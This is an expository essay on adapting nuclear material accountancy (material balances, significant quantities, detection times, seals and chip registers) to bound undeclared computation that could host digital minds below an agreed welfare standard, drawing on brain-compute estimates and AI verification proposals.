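# Accounting for Processors, Energy and Heat to Bound Undeclared Computation

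## The problem of completeness and how nuclear accountants approach it

Physical accounting for computation is a proposed way to check how much computing a group does, using records of its processors, the electricity it draws and the heat it gives off. The method borrows from nuclear material accountancy. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants around the world, uses this bookkeeping to check that no government has taken uranium or plutonium to make bombs. Researchers who study agreements on artificial intelligence have begun to propose similar accounts for AI data centres. The same accounts could help check compliance with any rule about computing that a group might break in private.

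One such rule would protect digital minds, meaning computer programs that may have experiences and can therefore fare well or badly. Suppose several self-governing communities run digital minds on computing hardware they own. All of them have accepted a minimum standard of welfare for the minds, and an inspectorate checks that each community meets it. This arrangement is hypothetical, so the evidence on how the checks might work comes from nuclear inspection and work on AI agreements.

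Suppose a community declares 10,000 accelerators, which are processors built for large amounts of parallel arithmetic, such as the GPUs in a data centre. Each can perform 10^15 operations (arithmetic steps such as additions) per second, and draws 1 kW when busy and 0.1 kW when idle, including its share of the server. The community gives the inspectorate a list of all the workloads it says run on these machines, and opens every declared workload to inspection. The inspectors find that all the minds on the list live above the minimum, but they have learned nothing about minds that are not on it. Their report would be the same if a second population, living in conditions that the standard forbids, were running on the same accelerators between the declared jobs, or on other accelerators in a building that the community never mentioned.

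### Correct declarations that leave things out

Nuclear inspectors call a declaration correct if what it states is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. The community in the example may have made a correct declaration. Inspecting the listed workloads more thoroughly would make the inspectors surer that it is correct, but not that it is complete.

For a long time the IAEA concentrated on correctness, checking the material that governments had declared at the places they had declared. The IAEA (2022) writes in its *Safeguards Glossary* ("safeguards" is its word for the whole inspection system) that the emphasis shifted after undeclared nuclear material and activities were discovered in some countries. The best-known case is Iraq in 1991. In 1993 the agency began a programme to test completeness as well. That work led to the Model Additional Protocol in 1997, a supplementary agreement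 that gives inspectors more information and access to more places in a country.

In a country whose agreement covers all its peaceful nuclear activity, the IAEA now tries to detect three things: diversion of declared material from declared sites, undeclared production or processing at declared sites, and undeclared material or activity anywhere in the country. Undeclared production at a declared site is easy to overlook. The operator of an inspected reactor might put extra uranium in it, leave it there until some turns into plutonium, and remove it. The operator would then have plutonium that the IAEA doesn't know about, even though the reactor is declared and every declared fuel rod is in its place.

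Completeness is harder to establish. For 2024, the IAEA could conclude that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 countries that had both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol. For 61 of them, it could conclude this only about declared material. A later European Union statement to the IAEA's board listed 75 countries with the stronger conclusion and 63 still under evaluation. Even the stronger conclusion means only that the IAEA evaluated everything it knows about a country and found no indication of diversion or undeclared work. The IAEA concedes that absolute assurance is not possible.

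### How a material balance works

Nuclear accountancy begins with a boundary around what the IAEA calls a material balance area, often a single plant. The accountants must be able to determine the quantity of material in every transfer across the boundary and, when they need to, the quantity inside. They take their readings at key measurement points, such as the loading bay, the store and the waste outlet, where the material is in a form they can measure. A large or complicated plant may need several balance areas, because the operator does not report movements within an area to the IAEA.

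For each area the operator keeps two figures. The recorded inventory, which the IAEA calls the book inventory, is the amount that ought to be there: the last measured stock, plus everything that has come in, minus everything that has gone out. The physical inventory is the amount that staff find when they measure what is on hand. The routine for comparing them, in the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008), is short. Staff take a physical inventory, list every change since the previous one, work out what the area should hold, adjust for rounding and for disagreements between the sender's weighing and the receiver's, and compare the result with what they found. The difference is material unaccounted for, or MUF:

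MUF = (opening inventory + receipts − shipments) − closing inventory

Receipts and shipments stand here for all increases and decreases, waste among them. Suppose that a plant making plutonium fuel opens the year with 40.0 kg of plutonium, receives 200.0 kg and ships 190.0 kg. Its books show that it should hold 50.0 kg. At the end of the year the staff measure 48.8 kg. The balance is then

MUF = (40.0 + 200.0 − 190.0) − 48.8 = 1.2 kg

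A positive figure means the staff found less material than the books recorded, and a negative figure means they found more. Neither proves anything by itself. The IAEA treats MUF as an estimate of how much material might have been available for diversion, not as a sign that anyone diverted it.

A MUF of zero doesn't prove that the operator is honest either, because the operator supplies the numbers. An operator who wants to remove 5 kg can record 195 kg of receipts instead of 200, or overstate the shipments, and the books will still balance. Other tricks on the IAEA's list include borrowing material from another plant during an inspection and replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies. The agency's inspectors therefore verify the terms of the equation themselves by counting, weighing and sampling, and the agency compares one plant's recorded shipments with another's recorded receipts. A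 community with accelerators to hide could similarly borrow machines from a neighbour on the day of the count or fill racks with empty cases.

Checks at the plant cannot reveal material that never crossed the boundary. Such material is missing from the receipts, the shipments and both inventories, so it has no effect on MUF. A government that mines its own uranium and processes it at a secret site can show inspectors flawless balances everywhere else. A closed balance is evidence of completeness only inside the boundary, and inspectors have to look for anything outside it by other means.

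### How much is missing, and for how long

Few real balances come out at exactly zero, so the IAEA had to decide how large a gap matters. It measures gaps against the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20% uranium-235). These figures allow for unavoidable manufacturing losses, so they differ from critical masses. The 1.2 kg missing in the example is 15% of a significant quantity.

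Inspectors need a time limit as well as an amount, because discovering a diversion after the bomb is built is of little use. The IAEA therefore estimates a conversion time for each kind of material, which is the time a well-prepared government would need to turn it into the metal parts of a weapon. Finished metal needs only shaping, while plutonium inside used reactor fuel must first be chemically separated. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2001), the edition before the current one, defined detection time as the longest allowable delay between a diversion and its discovery, and stated that it should roughly match the conversion time. It also gave fixed goals for detection time.

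| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium; 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, as oxide or another unirradiated compound | As above | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

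The goals matched the conversion times only loosely for the most dangerous material. A government that took finished metal the day after an inspection could have had weapon components ready well within the month. The agency could also allow itself more time in countries it had concluded were free of undeclared material. The IAEA's 2022 edition keeps the significant quantities and conversion times but drops the general table of goals. Detection time is now an estimate of the time available to detect a given step toward a weapon, and the agency uses it to plan how often to inspect.

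Nuclear inspectors also distinguish between abrupt and protracted diversion. In an abrupt diversion, somebody takes a significant quantity all at once, and inspectors hope to notice at an interim check. In a protracted diversion, somebody takes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity over the balance period, and the balance itself is the main defence. Hidden computation would probably resemble protracted diversion, using a few per cent of the machines' time every day. In either case, an inspectorate for digital minds would need to set the amount of hidden computation that it must not miss and the delay in detection that it can tolerate.

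### Items, bulk material and seals

How well a balance can close depends on the form of the material. Nuclear accountants call material an item when it comes in units they can identify individually, such as fuel assemblies or numbered drums. They call it bulk when it is loose, such as a liquid, gas or powder, or when it consists of many small pieces that are not individually identified, such as fuel pellets. Inspectors count items, so MUF should be exactly zero in an area that holds only items. Any other result means that something has gone wrong, even if it is only a clerical mistake.

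Bulk material has to be weighed or measured with instruments, and every measurement has some error. Some material also stays behind in pipes, filters and vessels. Accountants call this hold-up and mostly have to estimate it from models. A nonzero MUF is therefore normal. The IAEA publishes the relative error, as one standard deviation, that it expects when a well-run plant closes its balance: 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.5% for making plutonium fuel, 1% for plutonium reprocessing and 25% for a separate waste store. For the 200 kg that passed through the plant in the example, an error of 0.5% is 1 kg, so a MUF of 1.2 kg looks unremarkable. The error becomes a problem at larger plants. At a reprocessing plant that handles 800 kg of plutonium a year, an error of 1% is 8 kg, which is a whole significant quantity, and large plants have had this problem in practice.

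Accelerators can be counted as items because they have serial numbers. If the community's records list 10,000 machines and a count finds 9,990, somebody must explain where the other ten went. Electricity and heat behave like bulk material, since inspectors can know them only through meters, each with its own error. Accounts of computation will need to cover both, but only the count of machines has any prospect of matching the records exactly.

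Inspectors can count and measure material only during a visit, so they use containment and surveillance to cover the time between visits. Containment consists of walls, containers and other structures that keep people from reaching or moving material unnoticed, with seals that show whether anyone has opened them. Surveillance includes cameras, other recording devices and the inspectors' own observation. If last year's seal on a store is intact, inspectors need not measure the contents again, and a camera running during a count helps to ensure that nobody presents the same item twice. The agency regards accountancy as the fundamental measure and containment and surveillance as its complement. A broken seal does not prove that anyone has removed material, so inspectors measure the contents to find out.

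All of this depends on inspectors having access. Iran has kept them out of the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. A year later, the IAEA had no information on Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium, the Associated Press reported in *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026). In November the inspectors had still not returned, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), and Iran had not yet let them into an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it had declared the year before.

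### Computation leaves nothing to weigh

Nuclear accountancy relies on the conservation of matter. Plutonium missing from the store must be somewhere else, and the books show a gap until someone finds it. Computation is not conserved, so an accelerator that ran an undeclared workload in July may hold no trace of it in August. Nobody can take a closing inventory of past operations, so computation has no counterpart to closing inventory, the last term of the MUF equation.

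Inspectors can account for the processors, processor time and energy that computation needs. Processor time cannot be stored, so an hour in which an accelerator sits idle is lost. In a 30-day month the community's 10,000 machines offer 7.2 million accelerator-hours, enough for at most about 2.6 × 10^25 operations. Energy is conserved, and nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat, so inspectors can check that the two figures match as they should. The community's machines draw 1 MW when every accelerator is idle and 10 MW when every one is busy, so metered power gives some indication of how heavily the machines were used. The inspectorate can use such figures to estimate the total computation, then subtract whatever the declared workloads explain. The remainder, unaccounted computation, takes the place of MUF, but it rests on a longer chain of inference because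 machines can draw the same power while doing quite different amounts of arithmetic.

The contrast with nuclear material is a little less sharp than it sounds, because individual elements are not conserved inside a reactor. Uranium turns into plutonium, and the IAEA has operators record the change as "nuclear production" and "nuclear loss". While the new plutonium is in the core, the operator calculates its quantity from records of the heat the reactor has produced, rather than weighing it. Inspectors also already use heat to learn what a declared reactor has been doing. At some research reactors, the agency monitors the temperature and flow of the cooling water, calculates the reactor's power from them, and can tell from the result whether someone has been making undeclared material.

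The analogy has other weaknesses. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), advanced chips resemble nuclear material in that they are costly, easy to count and made through a concentrated supply chain. But unlike nuclear material, chips emit no radiation for border detectors to pick up. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) raises a more basic objection: the IAEA's authority depends on physical things, such as centrifuges that inspectors can count and traces of material that they can detect, and the capabilities of an AI system offer nothing comparable. That is a good reason to doubt any scheme that would infer a program's abilities, or a mind's welfare, from power readings. The objection is much weaker against accounts that measure only the amount of computing and leave the question of welfare to people who inspect the workloads.

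Processors are a better basis for such accounts than the other resources computation needs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the policy research institute RAND, compares the resources used in large AI systems by how specialised they are and how much space they take up. Data and algorithms fit on devices that are easy to hide. Electricity needs large installations but has many other uses, so tracking all of it would intrude on a lot of unrelated activity. High-end chips are specialised, and thousands of them fill a large building.

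The same paper adapts the IAEA's distinction between correct and complete declarations to computing. Baker and colleagues divide undeclared use into two kinds, which call for different evidence. The first is hidden use of declared machines, as when the community runs unlisted minds on some of its 10,000 accelerators, much as the reactor operator slipped extra uranium into an inspected core. Meters and records at the known site can provide direct evidence of this. The second is use of hidden machines, accelerators that the community never declared, whether in a separate building or in a corner of a known one. A secret building lies outside every balance area, so meters at the declared site cannot detect it, however good they are. Technical proposals often address only one kind. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, proposes a way to prove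 that no undeclared workload ran on a known cluster, and sets aside undeclared hardware entirely.

A community that wants to cheat will choose whichever route carries the smaller risk, so strong checks on one do little to make up for weak checks on the other. It may also use both. For example, it might run three hundred accelerators in an outbuilding and divert the working time of another three hundred in the declared hall. Each amount might fall below what the inspectors set out to detect, while the total exceeds it. Baker and colleagues suggest tightening the separate limits, for instance by setting each at half the total amount that the inspectorate is determined not to miss.

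## Deciding how much hidden computation matters

To set such limits, the inspectorate needs a threshold quantity, the smallest amount of hidden computation that it wants its accounts to detect. The obvious model is the significant quantity used for plutonium. The equivalent for computation would be the smallest amount for which nobody can rule out that a mind has lived in conditions below the minimum standard.

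Weapons physicists already knew roughly how much plutonium a bomb takes, but nobody has a comparable figure for the computation needed to produce a mind, or knows whether computation alone can produce one. The usual substitute is an estimate of the computation needed to do what a human brain does.

The inspectorate also has to choose a time period and a probability of detection. The IAEA glossary includes one kind of target that combines them, the probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given time. A target for computation would have the same form, such as a 90% chance of detecting a given number of hidden operations within a month.

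### Estimates from the human brain

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked how many operations per second would be enough to perform any cognitive task a brain can. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation interested in forecasting AI. He consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods.

Carlsmith gives most weight to counting the brain's signals. Neurons send electrical pulses, called spikes, to other neurons through junctions called synapses. Multiplying the number of synapses by the average firing rate gives the number of spikes through synapses each second, and multiplying that by the number of operations assumed for each one gives operations per second. In the physicist Max Tegmark's version, 10^11 neurons with 10^4 connections each, firing once a second, come to about 10^15 operations per second.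 Carlsmith finds 10^13 to 10^17 plausible using this method. Many earlier estimates fell in much the same range, but he warns against being reassured by the agreement, because they all used the same basic approach and would all be wrong if it were.

Another method starts from a part of the brain whose work engineers can imitate. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina's work takes 10^9 calculations per second and scaled this up to 10^14 for the whole brain. Carlsmith trusts such figures less, since the retina may not represent the rest of the brain well. He also considers a ceiling of about 10^22 operations per second, based on the brain's energy use and the physical limits on efficiency. The last method compares how fast brains and computers move signals. It gives 10^16 to 3 × 10^17, but he did not check those numbers closely.

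Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 operations per second are more likely than not enough to match a brain, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 are needed at under 10%. These are estimates of what would be enough. In his analogy, counting the bricks in an old bridge shows that this number can make a bridge, but not that a bridge needs that many. A clever program might match a brain with far fewer operations, so an inspectorate can't treat 10^15 as a minimum.

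Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, had the more demanding goal of copying the brain's internal workings as well as its results. They list eleven levels of detail, from broad functional modules down to quantum interactions. For most levels, they multiply the number of parts by the operations needed to update each part and the number of updates per second. The coarsest level with a figure has 10^13 connections between groups of neurons, each updated 100 times a second at one operation per update, for a total of 10^15 operations per second. The table shows how many of the example's accelerators four of the levels would require. The declared site in the example can perform 10^19 operations per second in total.

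| What the emulation tracks | Operations per second | Accelerators for one brain in real time | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 1 | 50 |
| Spikes of individual neurons | 10^18 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Electrical state of each part of a neuron | 10^22 | 10 million | 10,000 |
| The same, with chemical concentrations | 10^25 | 10 billion | 1 million |

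In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap, most participants expected emulation to need one of the last three levels, though Carlsmith suspects that the choice of participants influenced the answer. If the participants were right, the community could run at most ten emulated brains in real time, and none at the two finest levels. If the emulation had to include the electrical state of every part, the whole site would run one brain at a thousandth of normal speed, and a single subjective day would take almost three years. Even ten brains may be too many. Carlsmith points out that the figure for spiking neurons does not fit the roadmap's own method, which gives 10^19, and at that figure one brain would fill the site.

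Later work has not narrowed the range much. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, still call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain", because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful copy needs. Using a very simple model of the neuron and a moderately complex one, they found that emulating a human brain would require a large cluster, but no larger than the biggest that exist. Neither estimate is an upper limit, because both models leave out the brain's slower chemical signals and the long-term changes in synapses, so the emulation could not form new memories.

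*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) uses two methods that it describes as equivalent. One gives 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.7 × 10^18 operations per second and the other gives 6.2 × 10^18, about 70 times the lowest figure. Economic modellers have mostly used Carlsmith's number and allowed for error. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, starts from 10^15 and raises it about thirtyfold, arguing that the brain is unusually efficient. It then allows for an error of a factor of 100 in either direction.

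Zanichelli and colleagues report that most simulations update every neuron and synapse about 10,000 times a second, whether or not anything has happened. Programs that update only when a spike arrives can cut the computation by a factor of 100 or more, though the saving shrinks in dense networks that fire often. Better software might therefore reduce the computation needed to run a mind, whereas it can't reduce the plutonium needed for a bomb. The inspectorate would have to revisit its threshold every few years, mostly to lower it.

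### Matching a brain is not the same as suffering

None of these figures estimates how much computation it takes to suffer. A program could do everything a person can do without feeling anything, and Carlsmith explicitly leaves consciousness and moral patienthood (having interests that count morally) out of his definition of task performance. Sandberg and Bostrom list an emulation with subjective experience as a separate goal and then set it aside.

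The threshold could also be too high, since suffering may need much less computation than human ability does. Sandberg and Bostrom put a mouse's synapses at 0.1% of a human's and a rat's at 0.26%. If computation scales with synapses, as they assume, an accelerator that can run one human-sized mind at the coarsest level could run 1,000 mouse-sized ones. Covering mouse-sized minds under a common standard would mean either lowering the threshold by a factor of 1,000 or accepting that many more of them than human-sized minds could go unnoticed.

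So a brain's worth of computation is only a unit of account. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), which measures whole civilisations' computing in "brain-equivalents", treats the unit as rough and particular counts as reliable only to within a factor of ten. The uncertainty is probably larger when the question is welfare. The unit is still useful because the people who must decide what to tolerate can make sense of "possibly one mind for one year" but not "3 × 10^22 operations". A gap of that size would give inspectors a reason to find out what had been running, though it would not show that a mind had existed.

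### Why the threshold should count operations

Suppose that 10^15 operations per second are enough to run one mind. One mind then fills one accelerator, or 0.01% of the declared site. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so a mind-year, meaning one year as the mind experiences it, takes about 3 × 10^22 operations. The whole site could supply about 820 mind-years in a 30-day month.

It might seem simpler to set the threshold as a number of accelerators, or as a number of operations per second. But a digital mind need not run at the speed of a human brain. If the community ran one mind 1,000 times faster, on 1,000 accelerators, the mind would live through a year in under nine hours. A monthly check for long-running groups of machines could easily miss it. At a tenth of normal speed, the mind would need only a tenth of one accelerator's time and would take ten years to live through the same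 subjective year. All three versions use 3 × 10^22 operations. (The fast version assumes that the program divides neatly among 1,000 machines. Moving data between processors is already a bottleneck in brain simulation, so real speed-ups would probably be smaller.)

An inspectorate that counts operations also doesn't have to decide how many minds there are. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, points out that it is hard to count AI individuals that someone can copy, split or move between machines. One model on one cluster might hold conversations as a hundred different virtual friends, and it is unclear whether that makes one mind or a hundred. Shiller adds, however, that somebody still has to decide what a total of operations means.

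The threshold can then be written as

Q = M × c × 3.15 × 10^7

where Q is the threshold quantity in operations, M the number of mind-years that the inspectorate is determined not to miss, and c the operations per second that one mind needs at normal speed. The welfare standard should determine M. The value of c comes from the brain estimates, and it makes an enormous difference. Suppose the community hides 1% of its site's capacity for a year, which is 100 accelerators' worth:

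| Operations per second for one mind (c) | Minds per accelerator | Operations in a mind-year | Mind-years hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 100 | 3 × 10^20 | 10,000 |
| 10^15 | 1 | 3 × 10^22 | 100 |
| 10^17 | 0.01 | 3 × 10^24 | 1 |
| 10^21 | 0.000001 | 3 × 10^28 | 0.0001 (under an hour) |

If c is only 10^13, the declared site could hold a million minds, and a single accelerator could run a mind-year in less than four days. The IAEA's reasoning favours this cautious end of the range, because it bases the significant quantity on what it cannot exclude rather than what is most likely. But a lower c requires more accurate accounts. To detect one hidden mind-year in a year, they would have to be accurate to one part in a million of the site's capacity if c is 10^13, compared with one part in 10,000 if it is 10^15.

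### How quickly the inspectorate must notice

Time works differently for minds than for plutonium. Nuclear inspectors can use the conversion time, which is how long a government needs to turn plutonium into finished bomb parts. This is at least a week even if the government already has every facility it needs, has practised with substitute materials, and has built and tested the rest of the bomb, which are the assumptions that *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* recounts.

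Any harm to a hidden mind begins when the program starts, and the amount of harm depends on how much time the mind experiences before inspectors detect it. A mind running 1,000 times faster than a brain would experience 82 years, roughly a human lifetime, between monthly balances. To limit that to one year, the inspectorate would have to balance its accounts about every nine hours.

The same 82 mind-years could also consist of 1,000 minds living for one month each. Many people would think a single lifetime of misery is worse than a thousand bad months, but both cases use the same total number of operations. Inspectors could tell them apart only by examining the program.

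The balance period also matters for slow, steady hiding. If the threshold is one mind-year per month, a community can stay just below it every month and hide nearly twelve mind-years in a year. The inspectorate would also need an annual threshold, and would have to compare the sum of the monthly gaps against it.

### The scale of AI verification proposals

People who design checks on AI agreements have mostly aimed at far larger amounts of computation. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as what thousands of high-end chips can do over multiple months, and suggest that a practical agreement might start at hundreds of thousands of chips. At the bottom of the large-scale range, 1,000 of the example's accelerators running for 90 days perform about 8 × 10^24 operations, which is roughly 250 mind-years, or 25,000 if 10^13 operations per second are enough for a mind. A threshold of 100,000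 chips would not cover the example community, which owns only 10,000.

Baker and colleagues have good reasons for setting such a high threshold. They want to oversee the development and mass use of the most advanced AI systems, which take industrial amounts of hardware. With a lower threshold, inspectors would have to check small computing centres and even consumer devices. They would also need more precise methods, because inspectors who rely on sampling and approximation can struggle to tell small violations from noise. These reasons don't carry over well to welfare, because a mind that suffers on one accelerator suffers just as much even if the machine is too small to train a leading AI model.

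Their survey of methods also suggests that small amounts of computation are hard to detect. They think security features built into chips, and devices that intercept data passing between chips, might support rules on small-scale use. They doubt that power meters and similar sensors could, because a small workload can fall within the margin of error. Whistleblowers are also less likely when only a few people know. Physical accounts are therefore best suited to finding large hidden populations, and an inspectorate that cares about single minds will need other methods too.

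### Zero, or an amount to tolerate

One can argue that the only acceptable threshold is zero, because the standard protects each mind, and nobody who inspects prisons would set a tolerable number of tortured prisoners. Unlike plutonium, a hidden mind can also be copied to other accelerators as easily as any other file, so a small breach may grow before the next balance. Small tolerances also add up across communities. If a thousand communities each hid just under one mind-year a year, every account would pass and nearly a thousand mind-years would go undetected annually.

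No accounts could meet a threshold of zero. Every meter has some error, so every balance would show a discrepancy, and inspectors would have to treat each one as a violation or get used to ignoring them. They would also have no clear point at which to stop searching. Carlsmith mentions a chip that could perform about 10^14 operations per second and cost about $10,000 in 2020. If 10^13 operations per second is enough for a mind, one such chip could run ten, and the inspectorate would have to account for ordinary workstations. Self-governing communities might accept meters in a data centre but not in every office. Money spent looking for the last hidden mind-year also couldn't be spent on checking how the declared minds are treated.

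Much of the disagreement goes away if the permitted amount is zero and the threshold is only a goal for detection. Under the IAEA's system, a government that diverts 2 kg of plutonium has already broken its agreement, although the inspection goal is 8 kg. A common standard could likewise forbid running even one mind below the minimum, and penalise it however it was discovered, while the inspectorate stated separately how much it could expect to detect from its accounts. It should state that amount in mind-years, both for minds that need 10^13 operations per second and for minds that need 10^15. Otherwise people will read "no significant gap" as "no hidden minds", when a threshold of 1% of the site could miss 100 mind-years a year at 10^15 operations per second, or 10,000 at 10^13.

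### Memory as a second limit

A mind needs memory as well as operations, because its state must be stored while it runs. Carlsmith cautions that a computer with enough arithmetic but too little memory would not match a brain. The inspectorate can therefore set a second threshold, for working memory that the declared workloads do not account for.

Estimates of the brain's storage capacity vary at least as much as those for its operations. *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* starts with 5 to 10 bits of raw capacity per synapse, divides by ten to allow for redundancy, and multiplies by 10^15 synapses to get about 10^15 bits, or 125 terabytes. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* gives a figure 60,000 times larger, 7.5 exabytes. Sandberg and Bostrom list a much lower estimate by the psychologist Thomas Landauer, who used experiments on how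 fast people learn to arrive at about 1.5 × 10^9 bits, or 190 megabytes. His estimate covers only what a person remembers and excludes the machinery needed to remember it.

If the 125-terabyte figure is roughly right, a mind's memory needs make it harder to hide. The supercomputer El Capitan, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory for 1.74 × 10^18 operations per second. At that ratio, each accelerator in the example would have about 3 terabytes, which is a lot for an AI chip. One mind would then occupy the memory of 40 accelerators, or 0.4% of the site, which inspectors are more likely to notice than the 0.01% needed for its arithmetic. The gap between these shares may widen because processing power has grown much faster than memory. El Capitan has about 42,000 times the processing power of a leading machine from 2004 but only 540 times the memory.

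A determined operator has some ways around the memory limit. Copies of a mind could share whatever they have in common, as Shiller's hundred virtual friends share one model. An operator can also recompute information instead of storing it. In 2005 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses on 27 processors by regenerating the connections whenever the program needed them. One second of simulated activity took 50 days. Sandberg and Bostrom considered this method ill suited to emulating a real brain, because its particular connections have to be stored. Saving memory this way would also require more operations for each subjective second, which would leave a larger gap in the account of operations.

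## Declaring and counting the processors

Suppose the inspectorate sets its threshold at 1% of the declared site, equal to the work of 100 accelerators. The simplest way for the community to hide that much computation is to leave 100 accelerators undeclared. The inspectorate therefore starts by requiring the community to declare every processor it owns. It then checks the list against the machines and the records of the firms that made and sold them.

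Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would monitor both chips and the buildings that house them, but they expect tracking chips to be more reliable. They argue against trusting that nobody can run many processors outside a known building. A group of 5,000 H100s (an Nvidia accelerator much like those in the example) needs about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. About 500 data centres worldwide have more than 10 MW, so such a group would not stand out, and a government could hide several and link them. Inspecting every data centre would also waste effort, since over 80% of their electricity goes to non-AI work, and it would take inspectors into buildings that run classified networks. Chips come through a narrow supply chain, with fewer than 20 factories able to make them.

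A welfare inspectorate has even more reason to track chips, because its threshold is so low. A hundred accelerators draw 100 kW, about as much as 90 homes, and would fit in a garage. But the supply-chain argument weakens as the threshold falls, because many more factories can make a processor that might run one mind than can make the chips used to train a leading AI model.

### What counts as a processor

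A register limited to accelerators would leave out a lot of computation. Suppose each server holds eight of the community's accelerators and two ordinary processors, which run the operating system and feed the accelerators data. If an ordinary processor can perform 10^13 operations per second, the 2,500 in the hall together match 25 accelerators, a quarter of the threshold. If that speed is enough for a mind, they could run 2,500 minds.

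In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) proposes a "Hardware Inventory Report" that would cover these host processors, along with memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment. It is modelled on the itemised list of material that nuclear plants send to the IAEA. Krawec rates its feasibility as low at present because no international body has the power to demand it from AI companies. Communities that have already accepted an inspectorate do not face this obstacle.

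Consumer devices are harder to handle. Scher and Thiergart point out that cryptocurrency miners already pool computing hardware. They add that if people pooled gaming cards for AI work in the same way, inspectors would have to either miss these pools or intrude on private homes. They expect whistleblowers or intelligence agencies to notice a large pool. But if a gaming card performs 10^14 operations per second, 1,000 cards reach the threshold, and a few people could run that many in a warehouse.

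The IAEA can group many places that each use a little nuclear material into one "catch-all" balance area, instead of treating each as a plant. A community could follow this model by reporting its office computers and gaming cards as totals for each address, with occasional spot checks. The inspectorate would then have to add some of that total to the computation it cannot verify.

Some hardware has no obvious speed rating. Neuromorphic chips imitate neurons and may do nothing until a signal arrives, and analogue chips compute with voltages or light instead of discrete steps. Scher and Thiergart borrow their definition of an AI chip from American export controls, which are based on total performance, performance density and whether the maker markets the chip for data centres. The US government has already had to revise those criteria. A safer rule would require communities to declare any device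 above a modest size that is built for computing. The inspectorate would then rate unusual devices by running test programs on them.

### What the register records

The most detailed plan for a chip register is in an appendix to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). Baker presents it as a demonstration that nuclear methods could be adapted to chips, not as a recommendation. Each country would report the location, technical specifications and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip in its territory, and of the machines that make these chips.

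Baker would also let owners keep data-centre chips only in factories, data centres, stores and disposal plants, or in transit between them for a limited time. An accelerator found anywhere else would violate this rule, so inspectors would not need to prove what it was running.

For the example community, each entry would also give the machine's peak speed, memory and power draw, which the inspectorate will need to convert meter readings into operations. It would also say whether the machine is working, spare, under repair, in transit or scrapped. All communities should report to one register, so that an identifier appearing in two places reveals a borrowed or copied machine. Separate registers could each look correct despite the duplicate.

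The number of machines that inspectors cannot see needs a separate limit. If the community may have 2% of its accelerators in transit or under repair, 200 machines can be beyond the reach of a surprise check at any time, which is twice the threshold. Baker suggests requiring operators to hold each chip for a minimum period before sending it on, so that they cannot claim that whichever machines the inspectors ask to see have just left.

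### Balance areas and building plans

The community would divide its site into balance areas, guided by the IAEA's criteria for nuclear plants. Each area should be small enough for the balance to be accurate, and should use walls and doors that already control movement. The server hall can be one area, with every machine entering and leaving through a single monitored door. The repair shop should be another, because technicians there take accelerators apart and combine working pieces from several, so an item that went in whole may come out as spare parts. Giving each hall its own electricity supply also helps, because its meter then measures the power used by a known list of machines.

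Operators will want to keep some rooms private. Under the IAEA's rules, a government can ask for a special balance area around a commercially sensitive step. Inspectors then measure what crosses the area's boundary and stay out of the process inside. A community could use the same arrangement for a hall with confidential equipment, but not for a hall where inspectors have to look for extra machines.

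Inspectors who count the processors in one hall could miss a second hall behind a false wall. The IAEA guards against this with design information verification, in which inspectors compare a plant with the drawings its owner submitted, first when the plant is new and then periodically. In Baker's version for data centres, the owner declares the function of every room. Inspectors look for chips in rooms that should have none, cameras monitor some of those rooms between visits, and simple video or sound equipment can detect building work. Satellites could detect new construction from outside, as part of the wider search for undeclared sites.

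Inspectors should keep returning after a server hall closes, because an empty hall with working power and cooling could be back in use within days. The IAEA similarly does not treat a nuclear plant as decommissioned until it has confirmed that the material is gone and the essential equipment has been removed or disabled.

### Identities and seals

An identifier is useful only if it is hard to move to another machine. Anyone can copy a printed serial number, but a chip can hold a secret cryptographic key and use it to sign replies to inspectors, which proves that the replies came from that chip. Scher and Thiergart regard extraction of the key as the main weakness, since whoever had it could use another device to sign replies in the chip's place. An inspectorate would probably want at least two identifiers for each accelerator, such as an internal key and a photograph of fine scratches on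 the casing.

Seals reduce the need to check those marks again. The IAEA uses passive seals, which carry a unique number and markings and can be used only once, and active seals, which contain a battery-powered circuit that records every opening and closing. Active seals suit server racks because staff have to open the racks for repairs. If one accelerator in 20 fails each year, the community will replace about ten a week, and each replacement would destroy a passive seal. Inspectors also have to examine whatever the seal is attached to, because someone could unscrew a rack's back panel and leave the seal on its front door intact.

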